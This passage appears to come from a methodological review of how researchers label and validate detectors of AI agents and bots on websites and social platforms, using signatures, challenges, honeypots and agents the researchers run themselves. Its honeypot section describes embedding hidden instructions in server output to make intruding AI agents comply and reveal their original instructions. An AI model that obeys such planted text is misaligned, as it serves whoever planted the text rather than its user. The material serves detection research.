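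The category depends little on the technology, as two of Cloudflare's own products show. Browser Rendering, its remote browser service, is listed as a signed agent. URL Scanner runs on Browser Rendering but is a verified bot, because Cloudflare itself directs the scanner and gives it a separate signature.

The lists can also make a detector test circular. Cloudflare scores traffic by how likely it is to be automated, and Lee reports that Browser Rendering always gets a score of 1, the most automated end of the scale. If Cloudflare assigns that score because of the signature, then testing the score on signed requests only shows that Cloudflare recognizes the signature. Researchers should remove the signature headers before testing any detector that could use them, just as they should remove credit lines from commits.

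Changes in Cloudflare's rules can alter who enrols. Chowdhury reports that verified status no longer brings access by default, and that Cloudflare can revoke it from bots that violate a site's stated limits on using its content. Since 15 September 2026, sites that join Cloudflare have blocked crawlers in its Training and Agent categories from pages with advertising, unless the owner opts out. An operator that needs those pages now has less reason to identify its agent, so signed samples from 2025 and 2026 may not be comparable.

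### Agent Cards and decentralised identifiers

Agents that offer services to other agents can publish signed descriptions of themselves. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent find another and give it a task. Each service publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, skills and contact address. The publisher can sign the card to help others check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) review identity standards in *AI Identity* and note that A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols.

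An Agent Card is a poor label for a visitor to a website because it describes a service that accepts tasks, not the sender of a particular request. The publisher also writes the card's claims itself. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a script or a human operator could publish a card that advertises full reasoning abilities.

Careful annotation of the cards doesn't remove this limit. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, had two annotators rate 310 published cards as benign, suspicious or malicious. The annotators agreed on 300 (96.8%), with a kappa of 0.804 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and settled the other ten by discussion. They judged only what the cards said, and the researchers make clear that the labels don't verify how the services behave. A "benign" card could belong to a service with no language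 model behind it.

Decentralised identifiers let an agent have a checkable identity without joining a company's directory. The holder creates the identifier and links it to a public key. Another party, such as the agent's developer, can then sign a credential stating, for instance, that the identifier belongs to an AI agent. This could help researchers label agents that no commercial list includes. But Xu and colleagues observe that the identifier, like other credentials, proves only which key signed a message, not what kind of entity holds the key. The developer's statement helps only if the developer knows what software uses the key, and the operator may later connect the key to something else.

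Credentials can also make agents look like people. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. The others run them on shared keys or on credentials that originally belonged to people. A valid staff login therefore isn't enough to label an account as a known human.

### Challenges that look for a model

Websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Several open-source projects have reversed the idea to admit agents and keep people out. Some require the visitor to list prime numbers or compute a hash, a code derived from text by a fixed calculation. Xu and colleagues object that a ten-line script can do either, so a correct answer shows only that the visitor is automated.

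Moltbook, the forum for agents, uses an arithmetic problem written in deliberately garbled text. This is harder for a script than plain arithmetic because the script must first recover the question, but after that only a calculation remains. Xu and colleagues make the same criticism of Agent Captcha, which describes its calculations in ordinary language. Moltbook's task excludes scripts better the more its wording and garbling vary, because a programmer can write rules for a few patterns.

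*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes a system of challenges in which reading is meant to be the hard part. The system has a private library of 40 report templates, 208 names to insert and 291 questions, covering fields such as biochemistry and food safety. For each challenge, it chooses a template at random and fills in names and values. Each question has a small function that calculates the answer from those values. The visitor sees only the finished report and the question, and has to find the answer by reading.

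One of their examples is a 624-word report on laboratory tests of six substances. The question is which of two receptors, GABA-A or CXCR4, had the higher IC50, a measure of the concentration needed to block a process by half. The values are 0.14 and 8.35 micromolar, so the answer is CXCR4. But the report also gives IC50 values for the other four substances, and an early remark that the two receptors behaved alike turns out to be wrong. The system already has the values, so checking an answer takes almost no computing.

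Xu and Li gave the same 100 challenges to eight language models and two scripts. The models answered 772 of 800 correctly, or 96.5%, with individual scores from 85% to 100%. The script that looked for answers near words from the question got 21% right, and the one that used fixed patterns to extract facts got 4%. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, counting text read and written.

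When scripts far outnumber agents, a 21% success rate among scripts can leave most of the "agent" labels wrong. Suppose 100 agents and 900 scripts each attempt one challenge, with success rates of 96.5% and 21%. About 97 agents and 189 scripts would pass, so only a third of the visitors labelled as agents would be agents. If each visitor had to solve three challenges, about 90 agents and 8 scripts would pass, and 92% of the labels would be correct. This assumes that the three results are independent, which is doubtful because a script may be well suited to particular templates. Xu and Li suggest testing questions on simple scripts beforehand and discarding the easy ones.

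Xu and Li tested these two general-purpose scripts on unfamiliar questions, and a script written by someone who had studied the system would probably do better. Anyone who collects enough challenges can begin to reconstruct the templates and write rules for each, so Xu and Li recommend replacing the library from time to time.

### Using a time limit to exclude people

*Proof-of-Agentness* aims to separate agents from scripts, so its questions don't have to be hard for people. A patient person could read the laboratory report and answer correctly. An earlier design by Xu and colleagues, aCAPTCHA, sets a time limit. The visitor gets three technical passages in turn, each with a question to answer within 15 seconds. Later passages refer back to earlier ones, so the visitor also has to remember them.

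Xu and colleagues tested aCAPTCHA with one agent, Claude Code, in 20 sessions. Its median time per round was 7.1 seconds, and in 18 sessions (90%) it stayed within the time limit in every recorded round. That percentage measures only speed. A wrong answer ended a session, so they recorded only 47 of the 60 possible rounds (three per session). Every session has at least one recorded round, so each is missing at most two. At least seven sessions must therefore have ended early, and at most 13 of 20 (65%) can have passed. These results don't support their conclusion that the agent completes the protocol "reliably".

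They didn't test any people, but estimated that a person would need at least 148 seconds for a round of average length, with about 136 seconds for reading and 11 for typing. A person could read the question first and search the passage for the relevant name, so this isn't quite a minimum. A 15-second limit would probably still stop most people who work without help. A researcher who used the test for labels would need to confirm this with real participants, since every person who passed would be mislabeled as an agent in the validation sample.

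### What a correct answer shows

A person can paste a challenge into a chatbot and copy the answer back, and the tests in *Proof-of-Agentness* set no time limit that would prevent this. For aCAPTCHA, Xu and colleagues argue that any human step would take too long, and that if a model handles the whole exchange, the arrangement is an agent by definition. But a person could write a small program that sends each challenge to a model and returns the answer, then use the account by hand the rest of the time. Xu and colleagues accept that they can't exclude a person with suitable tools. Their definition counts anything that passes as an agent, which is enough for their protocol but not for a study that has to identify who or what runs the account.

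A script can also pass by having a model answer the challenge. Xu and Li look for evidence of a model's "participation", meaning that its output helps to interpret information, choose an action or produce a response. A model that only answers the challenge meets this standard, and they acknowledge that a script could do everything afterwards. Solving a challenge takes an average of 1,647 tokens, so if one solution allowed 1,000 posts, this would come to less than two tokens per post, which would hardly discourage anyone.

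Frequent challenges would connect the evidence more closely to what the visitor does, but they would also slow down ordinary agents. For a validation study, researchers could build the reading into the task, so that every choice of link or product depends on understanding a new passage. A script that consulted a model at each step would then be letting the model choose its actions, so it would be correctly labeled an AI agent under the definition used for the count.

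Some agents will fail the challenge because they don't answer it. Safety filtering stopped Claude Haiku 5.5 from answering two of the 100 questions, both about food safety. Xu and Li also sent the questions straight to the models, with instructions on how to reply. An agent shopping for its user would instead see the challenge as unexpected text on a web page, and a cautious agent may ignore it, as it may ignore instructions hidden in a honeypot. The 96.5% success rate therefore probably overstates how often agents would pass on real sites.

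Failures also vary by model. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash got 15 questions wrong, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got none wrong. A sample of visitors that passed would contain too few agents built on weaker models, and even fewer if each visitor had to pass several times.

### Recognising agents without a challenge

Xu and Li also studied whether a site can recognise agents from ordinary browsing. They recorded 720 visits to a test shopping site, where visitors had to put Wi-Fi adapters, a USB drive or wireless mice in a cart. Twelve people made 72 of the visits, six types of scripted bot made 432 and three types of agent made 216. Some of the bots imitated people by using real mouse and keyboard input, and others used software designed for agents.

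The researchers trained four classifiers on 40 features, such as clicks, scrolling and time between actions. They trained each classifier on two shopping tasks and tested it on the third. Average accuracy was 95.8%, and the best classifier labelled all 600 test visits correctly. The other three made mistakes only in telling bots from agents. One of them labelled 46 of the 360 bot visits as agents, and another labelled 47.

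The classifiers were tested on the same three types of agent they were trained on, all with models from one family. Sensitivity could fall sharply on an unfamiliar agent, as it did for the commit detector that had not been trained on Claude Code. The evidence about people is weaker still, because the test included only 24 visits by four participants. Even if those visits were independent, zero errors in 24 would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 12%. The detector on the example platform has a false-positive rate of 3%, and raising that to 12% would change the corrected count completely.

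A classifier's verdict also can't serve as a label for a second detector that uses the same clicks and timings. The "AgentScore" that Xu and Li propose combines such verdicts with other evidence on a scale from 0 to 100. A visitor gets 100 for solving a challenge or presenting a verified declaration such as a signature, and otherwise gets a score from the behavioural classifier. A researcher therefore needs to know which kind of evidence produced a score. Xu and Li warn that a script can use an authenticated identity, so a score of 100 may come from a visitor that isn't using a language model.

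### Signed and challenged cases in a validation sample

Researchers need to combine these methods to collect known agents. A signature links a request to a published key, and a series of solved challenges makes it likely that a model was involved. If the visitor's later actions also depend on reading new material, that is good evidence that a model is choosing them. Before testing a detector on these visits, researchers should remove the challenge pages as well as the signatures, because solving a challenge leaves unusual pauses and page requests that could reveal the label.

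Researchers shouldn't treat visitors that fail a challenge as known non-agents. Suppose the group studying the example platform collects 400 accounts that failed, and 15 of them belong to agents that gave a wrong answer or none. The detector flags 59% of those 15 and 3% of the other 385, about 20 accounts in total. Measured specificity drops from 0.97 to 0.949, and the corrected share of agents drops from 10% to 6.5%. A few mislabelled agents have this much effect because the detector flags agents about 20 times as often as people.

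Challenging a random selection of visitors helps because researchers then at least know how many didn't respond. If 60 of 1,000 pass, the researchers have 60 probable agents, all of which were able and willing to answer, and 940 visitors whose status is still unknown.

Signed samples also depend on who chooses to enrol. The IETF's *WG Action*, the notice that formed the Web Bot Auth working group, gives protection against impersonation and reputational damage as one reason for bots to authenticate themselves. Operators who hide their agents have no such reason, so signed samples miss those agents, as other declarations do.

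## Honeypots that attract agents

A honeypot is an account, website or server that researchers set up to attract automated visitors and record what they do. It needs no cooperation from operators, so it may record agents whose operators hide them and won't sign requests. Ordinary people have no reason to contact a honeypot, so researchers infer that whoever does is probably automated and label it accordingly.

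People sometimes do have a reason to contact a honeypot. A scripted bot can also contact one as easily as an AI agent can, so researchers need further evidence to say that a language model was involved.

### Bait accounts on Twitter

Lee, Eoff and Caverlee (2011), in *Seven Months with the Devils*, ran 60 honeypot accounts on Twitter for seven months and collected about 36,000 accounts that contacted the honeypots. The honeypots posted random messages and took no part in ordinary conversation, so a legitimate user had little reason to follow or message one. After filtering, the dataset contains 22,223 accounts, which other researchers later used to train bot detectors.

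The accounts in this collection were originally labelled "content polluters", a term that covers spammers, people who spread malware and others who abuse the platform. A content polluter isn't necessarily a bot. Contact with a honeypot makes automation likely, but a person can also promote a product or follow thousands of strangers by hand. Yet *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) describes about 15,000 of these accounts as manually verified bots.

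Varol and colleagues trained a detector on these accounts and a set of human ones. It reached an AUC of 0.95 on other accounts from the same data, but only 0.85 on active accounts that they had sampled from late 2015 onwards and labelled by hand. They attribute the drop to newer bots being more sophisticated. In a model trained on both kinds of data, scores clustered near 0.9 for the honeypot bots and near 0.6 for the newer bots, on a scale from 0 to 1.

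Newer bots may not explain the whole drop. The hand-labelled sample took equal numbers of accounts from each tenth of the detector's scoring range, so a larger share of its accounts were ambiguous than on Twitter as a whole. Pairs of annotators also agreed on only 75% of accounts, so some of the detector's apparent errors may have been the annotators' own. Still, the higher figure measured how well the detector recognised accounts like those in the honeypot data. A researcher who used it to correct a count of Twitter's bots in 2015 would have trusted the detector too much.

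### Bots that answer keywords

*TBTrackerX*, which Akhtar, Masood and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, used bait resembling ordinary requests for help to find "trigger bots" on X. These accounts watch for certain words and reply to whoever uses them. A honeypot account posted short messages asking for help with, for example, MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet. Each message contained one of ten keywords and a timestamp to make it unique. During March 2024 the account received 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts. Many sent the supposed victim to a fake support address.

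Seven of the keywords attracted scams or sellers of illicit goods. The other three ("logo", "graphic designer" and "essay") attracted offers of freelance work from accounts that Akhtar and colleagues call benign bots. For these accounts, a reply is much weaker evidence of being a bot, because a freelance designer has an obvious reason to answer someone who wants a logo. The researchers' own observations also suggest that people were involved. They attribute the variety of these accounts' devices and wording to real people, and one of the accounts asked about the timestamp in the honeypot's message.

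Three annotators nevertheless judged 96% of the roughly 840 accounts that were still active to be bots and 4% to be human. Those accounts included 196 of the supposedly benign ones. Even if every account judged human was a freelancer, the annotators must have labelled about 160 of those 196 as bots. They looked for repeated phrases, shared templates and regular posting times, but a person who pastes the same sales pitch under dozens of posts can produce those too. The 4% figure is therefore weak evidence that the honeypot attracted few people.

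Akhtar and colleagues ran two detectors of machine-written text on the replies to find out whether language models had written them. The larger detector flagged more than three-quarters of the accounts in three of the four groups. In the fourth, which offered fake giveaways, it flagged only 23%, probably because many of those replies said little more than "DM me". The researchers had no replies of known origin to test the detectors on. They judged the larger detector better because it flagged more accounts, but the extra flags may have been false alarms.

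The fake support accounts give particular reason for doubt because the larger detector flagged more than 80% of them, yet 51% of their replies contained brackets around an inserted email address. The brackets suggest that a program was filling in a template. A language model may have written the template, or software that swaps synonyms may have produced the variations.

As with the leaked refusals, a script may have chosen whom to answer even if a model wrote the text. Akhtar and colleagues found that the accounts responded to the keyword and ignored the rest of the message, which a simple script can do. The scam accounts are therefore reasonably good examples of automated accounts but poor examples of AI agents in the sense used for the count.

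Keyword choice also affects which behaviours a validation sample contains. More than 75% of the giveaway accounts posted in bursts, with at least five replies in a row no more than 15 seconds apart. More than 80% of the fake support accounts waited at least five minutes between replies. A detector that looks for rapid posting would have high sensitivity on the first group and low on the second, although both came from the same honeypot in the same month.

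Researchers can study this effect by varying the bait. In *A Taste of Tweets*, Yang, Zhang and Gu ran honeypot accounts with deliberately different social behaviour for five months to learn how Twitter spammers choose their targets. The same design could show which agents respond to only one kind of bait, but it would miss agents that respond to none.

### Websites with no human visitors

Honeypot websites can exclude people more thoroughly than bait accounts do. Li, Amin Azad and colleagues used them in *Good Bot, Bad Bot* because researchers need labelled bots to build a detector, but often need a detector to find the bots. They set up 100 websites under domain names that had never existed before, and didn't advertise them, link to them from other sites or submit them to search engines. Over seven months in 2020, the sites received 26.4 million requests from 287,017 internet addresses.

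The researchers also checked whether people could have reached the servers by accident. Two outside domains pointed to the servers by mistake, but they accounted for only 0.14% of the addresses. Almost all the traffic must therefore have come from bots, apart from occasional visits by operators checking what their bots had found. The resulting labels of automation are among the best available.

The 2020 honeypot visits are unsuitable as labels of AI agents. They predate ChatGPT, so hardly any of the visitors can have used a language model to choose their actions. Fewer than 1% of sessions ran JavaScript, the code behind most interactive web pages, and half of the IP addresses sent a single harmless-looking request. An AI agent that shops or fills in forms usually operates a full browser and leaves a much longer record of clicks and page loads. A detector's sensitivity on the 2020 traffic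 would be almost no guide to its sensitivity on such agents.

The same traffic could still be useful as a sample of known non-agents. A researcher could run an agent detector on it to measure how often the detector mistakes simple scripts for agents, much as others use old essays to measure false alarms in text detection. This test wouldn't measure how often the detector flags people, because hardly any people visited these sites. It would also need newer scripts, because scripts have changed since 2020.

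Li and colleagues also report that at least 86.2% of bots misstate their identity, but this figure applies only to 30,233 clients that claimed to be Chrome or Firefox. The researchers checked these claims against the way each client opened an encrypted connection. A program begins by listing the encryption methods it supports, and different programs send different lists. Chrome also inserts random values, so a client that leaves them out is almost certainly not Chrome.

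This check exposed 10,041 of the 12,148 clients that claimed to be Chrome and 17,819 of the 18,085 that claimed to be Firefox. That is 27,860 false claims, or 92% of the 30,233 clients. The paper doesn't explain why it gives the lower percentage. Most of the supposed browsers were simple programs built with common software libraries or command-line tools.

Claims to be a search engine were more reliable. Of 317,820 requests made in a search engine's name, 92.3% came from the company named. Sites can verify these claims by looking up the sender's address, which may discourage impostors. But only 61 of the 2,284 requests made in the name of the Chinese search engine Baidu were genuine, so researchers who label visitors by their user-agent strings should check each name separately.

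A bot can also use more than one internet address. Li and colleagues put a code in each link to record which address received it. Of the requests that carried a valid code, 42.8% came from an address other than the one recorded, mostly because large crawlers collect links from one set of addresses and visit them from another. Treating 287,017 addresses as independent bots would give some operators far too much weight in a validation sample and make the estimated sensitivity look more precise than it is.

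### Servers that test for a language model

A honeypot can also include a test for language models. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) built one at Palisade Research to look for AI agents that try to break into computers. They adapted Cowrie, an open-source program that imitates a poorly protected server and records what intruders type. They ran it at ten internet addresses in several countries, gave some of them sensitive-sounding domain names and listed them on search engines that hackers use to find exposed machines.

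Their method sorts visitors into scripted bots, people and AI agents. To separate agents from scripts, they placed instructions in text that the server shows its visitors, such as the login greeting or the output of common commands. One instruction is to enter an otherwise meaningless command before continuing. Another requires general knowledge to complete the command. A script that sends a fixed list of commands ignores this text, but a language model reads it and may follow the instructions. If a visitor complies, the honeypot then displays a question about the visitor's original instructions.

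A person can also read and follow the embedded instructions, so Reworr and Volkov measure response time as well. In their own tests, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read, think and type. Response time can't replace the embedded instructions, because most attacks on the public honeypot also responded in under 1.7 seconds, and nearly all of those must have been scripts.

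Reworr and Volkov's honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and eight potential AI agents in about three months. A visitor counted as a potential agent if it followed an embedded instruction, and as a confirmed agent only if it also responded quickly. They describe one session that met both conditions, with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, although the visitor didn't reveal its original instructions. In another session, the visitor followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands. They think this visitor was probably a person, so the eight potential agents may include some people.

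Eight in eight million is about one potential agent per million attempts, but that isn't the share of attackers that were agents. A single attacker can make thousands of attempts, and a script that guesses passwords will make many more than an agent that looks around after logging in. The result also dates from January 2025, and Reworr and Volkov called it preliminary. It shows how rarely this honeypot detected an agent in its first months and can't be used to estimate how common such agents are now.

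### Slow agents and people with AI tools

The two tests label agents correctly only when the agents are fast and follow the embedded instructions. Other visitors can be mislabeled.

| Visitor | Follows the instruction | Replies quickly | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script with a fixed list of commands | no | usually | scripted bot |
| Person who plays along | yes | no | probably a person |
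| Fast agent that complies | yes | yes | AI agent |
| Agent that waits for its user's approval | yes | no | probably a person |
| Agent that ignores the instruction | no | either | not an agent |
| Person whose software has a model read and reply | yes | yes | AI agent |

The 1.7-second limit reflects one set of agents running on one model. An agent that reasons at length before each command, or runs on slow hardware, could easily exceed it. Claude Code usually took longer in the aCAPTCHA experiment, although it had more text to read. Operators can also add delays on purpose. An agent that asks its user to approve each command will be slower still, but it counts as an AI agent here because a model chooses the commands and the user only accepts or rejects them.

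People with AI tools create the opposite problem. Someone who pastes the server's text into a chatbot by hand will usually be slow enough to count as a person. But as with the challenges in the previous section, a person's software can pass both tests by having a model read the text and reply, and the person may then take over the session. The label should therefore cover only the automated part.

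Researchers could reduce these errors by measuring response times for many current agents and for real people on the same honeypot. They could also record response times without using them to assign labels. The group would then consist of visitors that followed the instruction, including some people, and researchers could report how the results change when they exclude slow visitors.

Agents that ignore the instruction are harder to identify. Reworr and Volkov compared several wordings on their own agents and found that a message presented as important information for the model worked better than a direct order to disregard earlier instructions. They also found that agents were less likely to reveal their original instructions than to carry out an extra task. The number of agents the honeypot detects therefore depends on the wording. If developers train later models to resist hidden instructions,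 detections could fall even as the number of agents rises.

### Which agents stay away

Honeypots attract agents that roam, search for targets or answer strangers. The measures that keep people away also exclude many other agents. An agent that books flights for one user opens sites that the user names or a search returns, so it won't reach a site that nobody links to and no search engine lists. An agent that answers messages only from its owner's contacts won't reply to a stranger who needs help with a cryptocurrency wallet. To study such agents, researchers have to invite them to an instrumented site, a method the next section covers.

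A less restrictive honeypot attracts more kinds of agent, but also more people. A honeypot website that appeared in search results might attract shopping agents, but it would also attract human shoppers. The logo request on X likewise probably reached freelancers as well as bots. Researchers therefore often have to choose between a narrow sample with reliable labels and a broader one with doubtful labels.

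Some operators also know how to avoid traps. Li and colleagues added a decoy entry to each site's robots.txt, the file that tells automated visitors which pages to stay out of. The entry pointed to a supposed password file, and no visitor opened it. The researchers suggest that bot authors have learned to recognise this common trick, though only 2.2% of sessions requested robots.txt. They also found that bots tend to identify a site's software before attacking it, so a honeypot that runs the wrong software may record only a brief first visit.

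Attackers who target a specific victim may never visit a honeypot. Li and colleagues note that well-known websites face bots built only for them, and Reworr and Volkov make a similar point about attackers who pursue better-protected systems. These attackers may be more skilled than those who try every server on the internet. If their agents are also harder to detect, sensitivity measured on honeypot visitors will overstate the detector's sensitivity to agents in general.

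Scripted bots can distort the estimate even more. Suppose the group studying the example platform collects 200 accounts from a honeypot and treats them all as AI agents, but 150 are scripts. The detector flags 59% of the 50 agents and 95% of the scripts, or 172 accounts in total. Its measured sensitivity is then 0.86 instead of 0.59, and the corrected share falls from 10% to 0.056 / 0.83, or 6.7%. Collecting more accounts from the same honeypot would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. To remove the scripts, the group would need to test whether each account uses a language model, and would then have to determine which agents the test had also removed.

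### When the detector uses the same signals as the label

Honeypot labels become circular when the detector relies on the behaviour that produced them. Suppose half of the agents in a population reply within 1.7 seconds, and a detector flags every visitor that does. If the honeypot labels only these fast visitors as agents, the detector will catch all the labelled agents and appear to have a sensitivity of 100%, when its true sensitivity is 50%. An agent count corrected using the apparent sensitivity would be half the true number, even if the detector never flagged a non-agent.

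The same thing happens when a detector looks for visitors that follow embedded instructions. Every labelled agent has already followed one, so the test can't measure how many agents would refuse. The unusual command a compliant agent enters can also reveal the label, as challenge pages can. Researchers should give the detector only what happened before the visitor saw the instruction, and leave out response times if they used them to assign the label.

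With bait accounts, a detector can be tested on what the caught accounts wrote elsewhere. Akhtar and colleagues collected up to 100 of each account's recent replies to other users, which would suit this purpose. Such a test leaves out the conversation with the honeypot, but the sample still consists of accounts that were caught because they tend to reply to other users. The researchers had checked their keywords by looking for accounts that posted almost nothing except replies, repeated the same contact details and sent similar messages. A detector that uses any of these signs will do well on the caught accounts, but may do much worse on an agent that mostly writes its own posts.

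## Agents run by researchers and people known to be human

A researcher who starts an agent knows that it is one and doesn't have to infer this from a signature, a solved puzzle or a reply to bait. Researchers can be nearly as sure that the people they recruit are human. They can use the two groups to estimate both rates that the correction formula needs. The labels are usually correct, but researchers can be much less sure that their agents behave like the agents other people run, or that recruits behave like a platform's users.

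### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website for *FP-Agent* and sent seven browser agents to it. Five are commercial products: OpenAI's Atlas Agent and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open source. The researchers left out Google's Project Mariner because it was still in beta and couldn't complete the tasks.

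Each agent made 1,000 visits, split equally among booking a flight, putting keyboards in a shopping cart and replying to a forum thread. Every visit had its own page address containing ten random characters, and the server rejected requests for any other address. The address therefore showed which agent or person had made the visit. For the human visits, 56 undergraduates did each task three times on their own computers. That would make 504 visits, but the paper reports 546.

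The researchers recorded 418 features of the browser and computer, such as screen size and fonts, and 50 features of behaviour, such as typing and scrolling. They trained a classifier, also called FP-Agent, to assign each visit to one of the seven agents or to the human class, using 80% of the visits for training and the rest for testing. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses members of a class or wrongly puts others into it. The score was 0.82 with browser features alone, 0.9994 with behaviour alone and 1.0000 with both.

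With browser features alone, the classifier recognised the students and four of the seven agents perfectly. It made errors only on Atlas Agent, Browser Use and Claude, which sometimes had identical browser features. With behavioural features it made almost no errors in any class, which the typing measurements explain.

| Visitor | How it enters text | Average gap between keys | Average time a key stays down |
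|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Agent | triggers a paste | none recorded | none recorded |
| ChatGPT Agent | pastes with Ctrl+V | none recorded | 66.6 ms |
| Comet | triggers a paste | none recorded | 3.0 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | fills the field directly, types on request | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Browser Use | types | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Skyvern | types up to 20 characters, fills in the rest directly | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
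| Manus | types | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Students | type | 120.4 ms | 97.5 ms |

None of the agents moved the mouse across the page as a person does. The pointer jumped straight to whatever the agent clicked.

An F1 score across eight classes is not a substitute for sensitivity or specificity. Mistaking Claude for Atlas Agent lowers F1 but doesn't change the number of agents counted. Even the classifier that used only browser features seems to have done very well for counting agents.

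That success may be due more to the researchers' computers than to the agents. The students used their own computers, while the locally run agents used the study's MacBook, Windows laptop and Linux desktop. A classifier could separate most of these agents' visits from the students' by recognising the three machines. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may share browser features in practice. For example, Claude for Chrome installed on someone's home computer will usually have that computer's features.

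The same problem affects their test of whether the classifier works on an unfamiliar task. When they trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 using behavioural features alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights. With both kinds of feature, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. But the same machines appeared in all three tasks, so part of the difference probably comes from the classifier recognising those machines.

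The 7,000 agent visits also contain much less information than 7,000 independent cases would, because repeated runs of one product are very similar. Most visits in the test set therefore probably closely resembled visits in the training set. The results give a precise estimate of how well the classifier recognises these seven products, but little evidence of how well it would recognise others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that FP-Agent isn't designed to identify agents it hasn't seen.

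The evidence from human visits is even more limited. Using both kinds of feature, the classifier correctly identified all of about 109 human visits (a fifth of 546). Even if those visits were independent, zero errors would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 2.7%, close to the 3% of the detector on the example platform. The uncertainty is greater because each student made several visits.

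### One agent in seven

Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's two free controls for AI traffic and had each agent repeat the tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked Manus, but the other six agents finished them. On this sample, FP-Agent's sensitivity is 100% and Cloudflare's is 14%.

Cloudflare's figure depends on weighting each product equally. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it declared itself. The same controls would catch at least half of agent visits to a site where Manus made half of them, but might catch none on a site visited only by the other six agents.

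The comparison also favours FP-Agent, which was trained on these seven agents. Cloudflare's free controls are aimed largely at crawlers, and the test recorded only what they blocked, which may differ from what Cloudflare recognised. ChatGPT Agent was one of the first agents on Cloudflare's list of signed agents, so Cloudflare may well have identified it and let it through. To measure a detector's sensitivity, a researcher needs its classification of each visit before any rule for handling the visit is applied.

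### People and agents on the same computers

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, a group led from the French research institute Inria, made their human visits on the same two Linux machines that ran their local agents, so hardware alone couldn't separate a person from a local agent. The human class is very narrow, though, because the people were the researchers themselves, who knew what the study was for.

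Their sample also includes scripted bots, which FP-Agent's lacks. They ran 12 tools. Three fetch pages without a browser, three follow a script in a browser, and they classify the other six as agents based on language models. A study that counts agents needs scripted bots as known non-agents, because without them a detector that flags all automation would look perfect.

Each page displayed a new identifier, and in most runs the agent had to submit it in a form. The researchers used the identifier to link each visit to its browser data, then matched that data to server logs and network records by IP address, cookie and time. Of 1,449 visits, 1,383 remained in the final dataset. Cloudflare had blocked 61 of the others before they reached the server, including 40 by BrowserUse (which Wang and colleagues call Browser Use). Because a detector had already caught these 61 visits, sensitivity measured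 on the rest could be slightly too low.

The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the tools and the human visits apart, leaving out the three tools without a browser. Classifiers using only IP addresses were 59.6% accurate, and those using only the opening messages of encrypted connections were 45.4% accurate. Local agents were hard to separate on this evidence because they shared a network and much of their software. Cloud agents were easier to separate. Browser features alone gave 93.1% accuracy, and the only errors were between two modes of BrowserUse, which wouldn't affect a count of agents. Combining all the evidence gave 99.3% accuracy.

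Researchers who run a tool themselves may still not know whether it is an AI agent. One of the six, Crawl4AI, is mainly a crawler, and Fayolle and colleagues asked it only to fetch the identifier from the page. A language model may have read the page without choosing any action. Researchers have to check how such a tool works before labelling it an AI agent.

### Bots and followers for sale

Agents that researchers run with default settings share a weakness with declared agents, since nobody has tried hard to hide them. Researchers can buy better-hidden cases. For *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues ordered traffic from 20 services that advertise realistic visitors to website owners who want to inflate their audience. They gave each seller a different page address and ignored requests for any other address. In three months they received 507,080 requests.

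They ran two commercial detectors on this traffic. DataDome, advertised as 99% accurate, caught 55.4% of the requests, and BotD, advertised as 99.5% accurate, caught 47.1%. (The paper's abstract swaps the two miss rates.) The results varied by seller. DataDome missed 2.6% of one seller's requests and 97.1% of another's. For one seller, DataDome missed 75% of requests and BotD missed 10%, while for another, DataDome missed 11% and BotD missed all of them. Which detector does better therefore depends on which sellers are in the sample.

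The largest seller sent 121,500 requests and the smallest sent 382. Counting every request equally gives the largest seller about 300 times the influence of the smallest, only because the orders differed in size. Researchers should report the rate for each seller. If they want a single figure, they should weight each seller by its share of the traffic they are studying, though they will rarely know that share.

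Buying traffic shows who supplied a visit but not how the seller produced it. A seller could pay people to click, although many of the requests in this study had combinations of browser features that no real device would produce. Nothing in the study suggests that language models chose the bots' actions, and loading a page to raise its visitor count doesn't require a language model. The purchased traffic is therefore a sample of evasive scripted bots, useful for measuring how often an agent detector mistakes such bots for agents.

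Researchers have also bought social media accounts. Two of the Twitter datasets that Hays and colleagues examined consist of fake followers from online markets. These accounts do little besides follow the buyer, and simple rules separated them from human accounts with 94% accuracy. A detector's sensitivity on them would be a poor guide to its sensitivity on an agent that constantly argues with strangers. Buying followers or visits also pays people who defraud advertisers and platforms, so researchers should buy no more than they need.

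### Agents in live communities

Researchers can also put agents into a real community where, unlike on a test website, they respond to other accounts. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week to study how an agent's settings affect what it writes. Accounts like these could also serve as known agents in a validation sample.

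Nine of the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other four each used a different model. Some had different personality files or operating rules. Of two agents with the same model and software, one instructed to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, while the other, which had an explanatory personality, averaged 261. A detector that needs a certain amount of text could detect the second and miss the first, so its sensitivity on researcher-run agents would partly depend on which personalities the researchers had written.

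Researchers also need to check these labels against what appeared in public. Moltbook hides posts until the agent solves an arithmetic challenge, and its rate limits block some activity. An agent's log can therefore include a comment that no outside detector could have seen.

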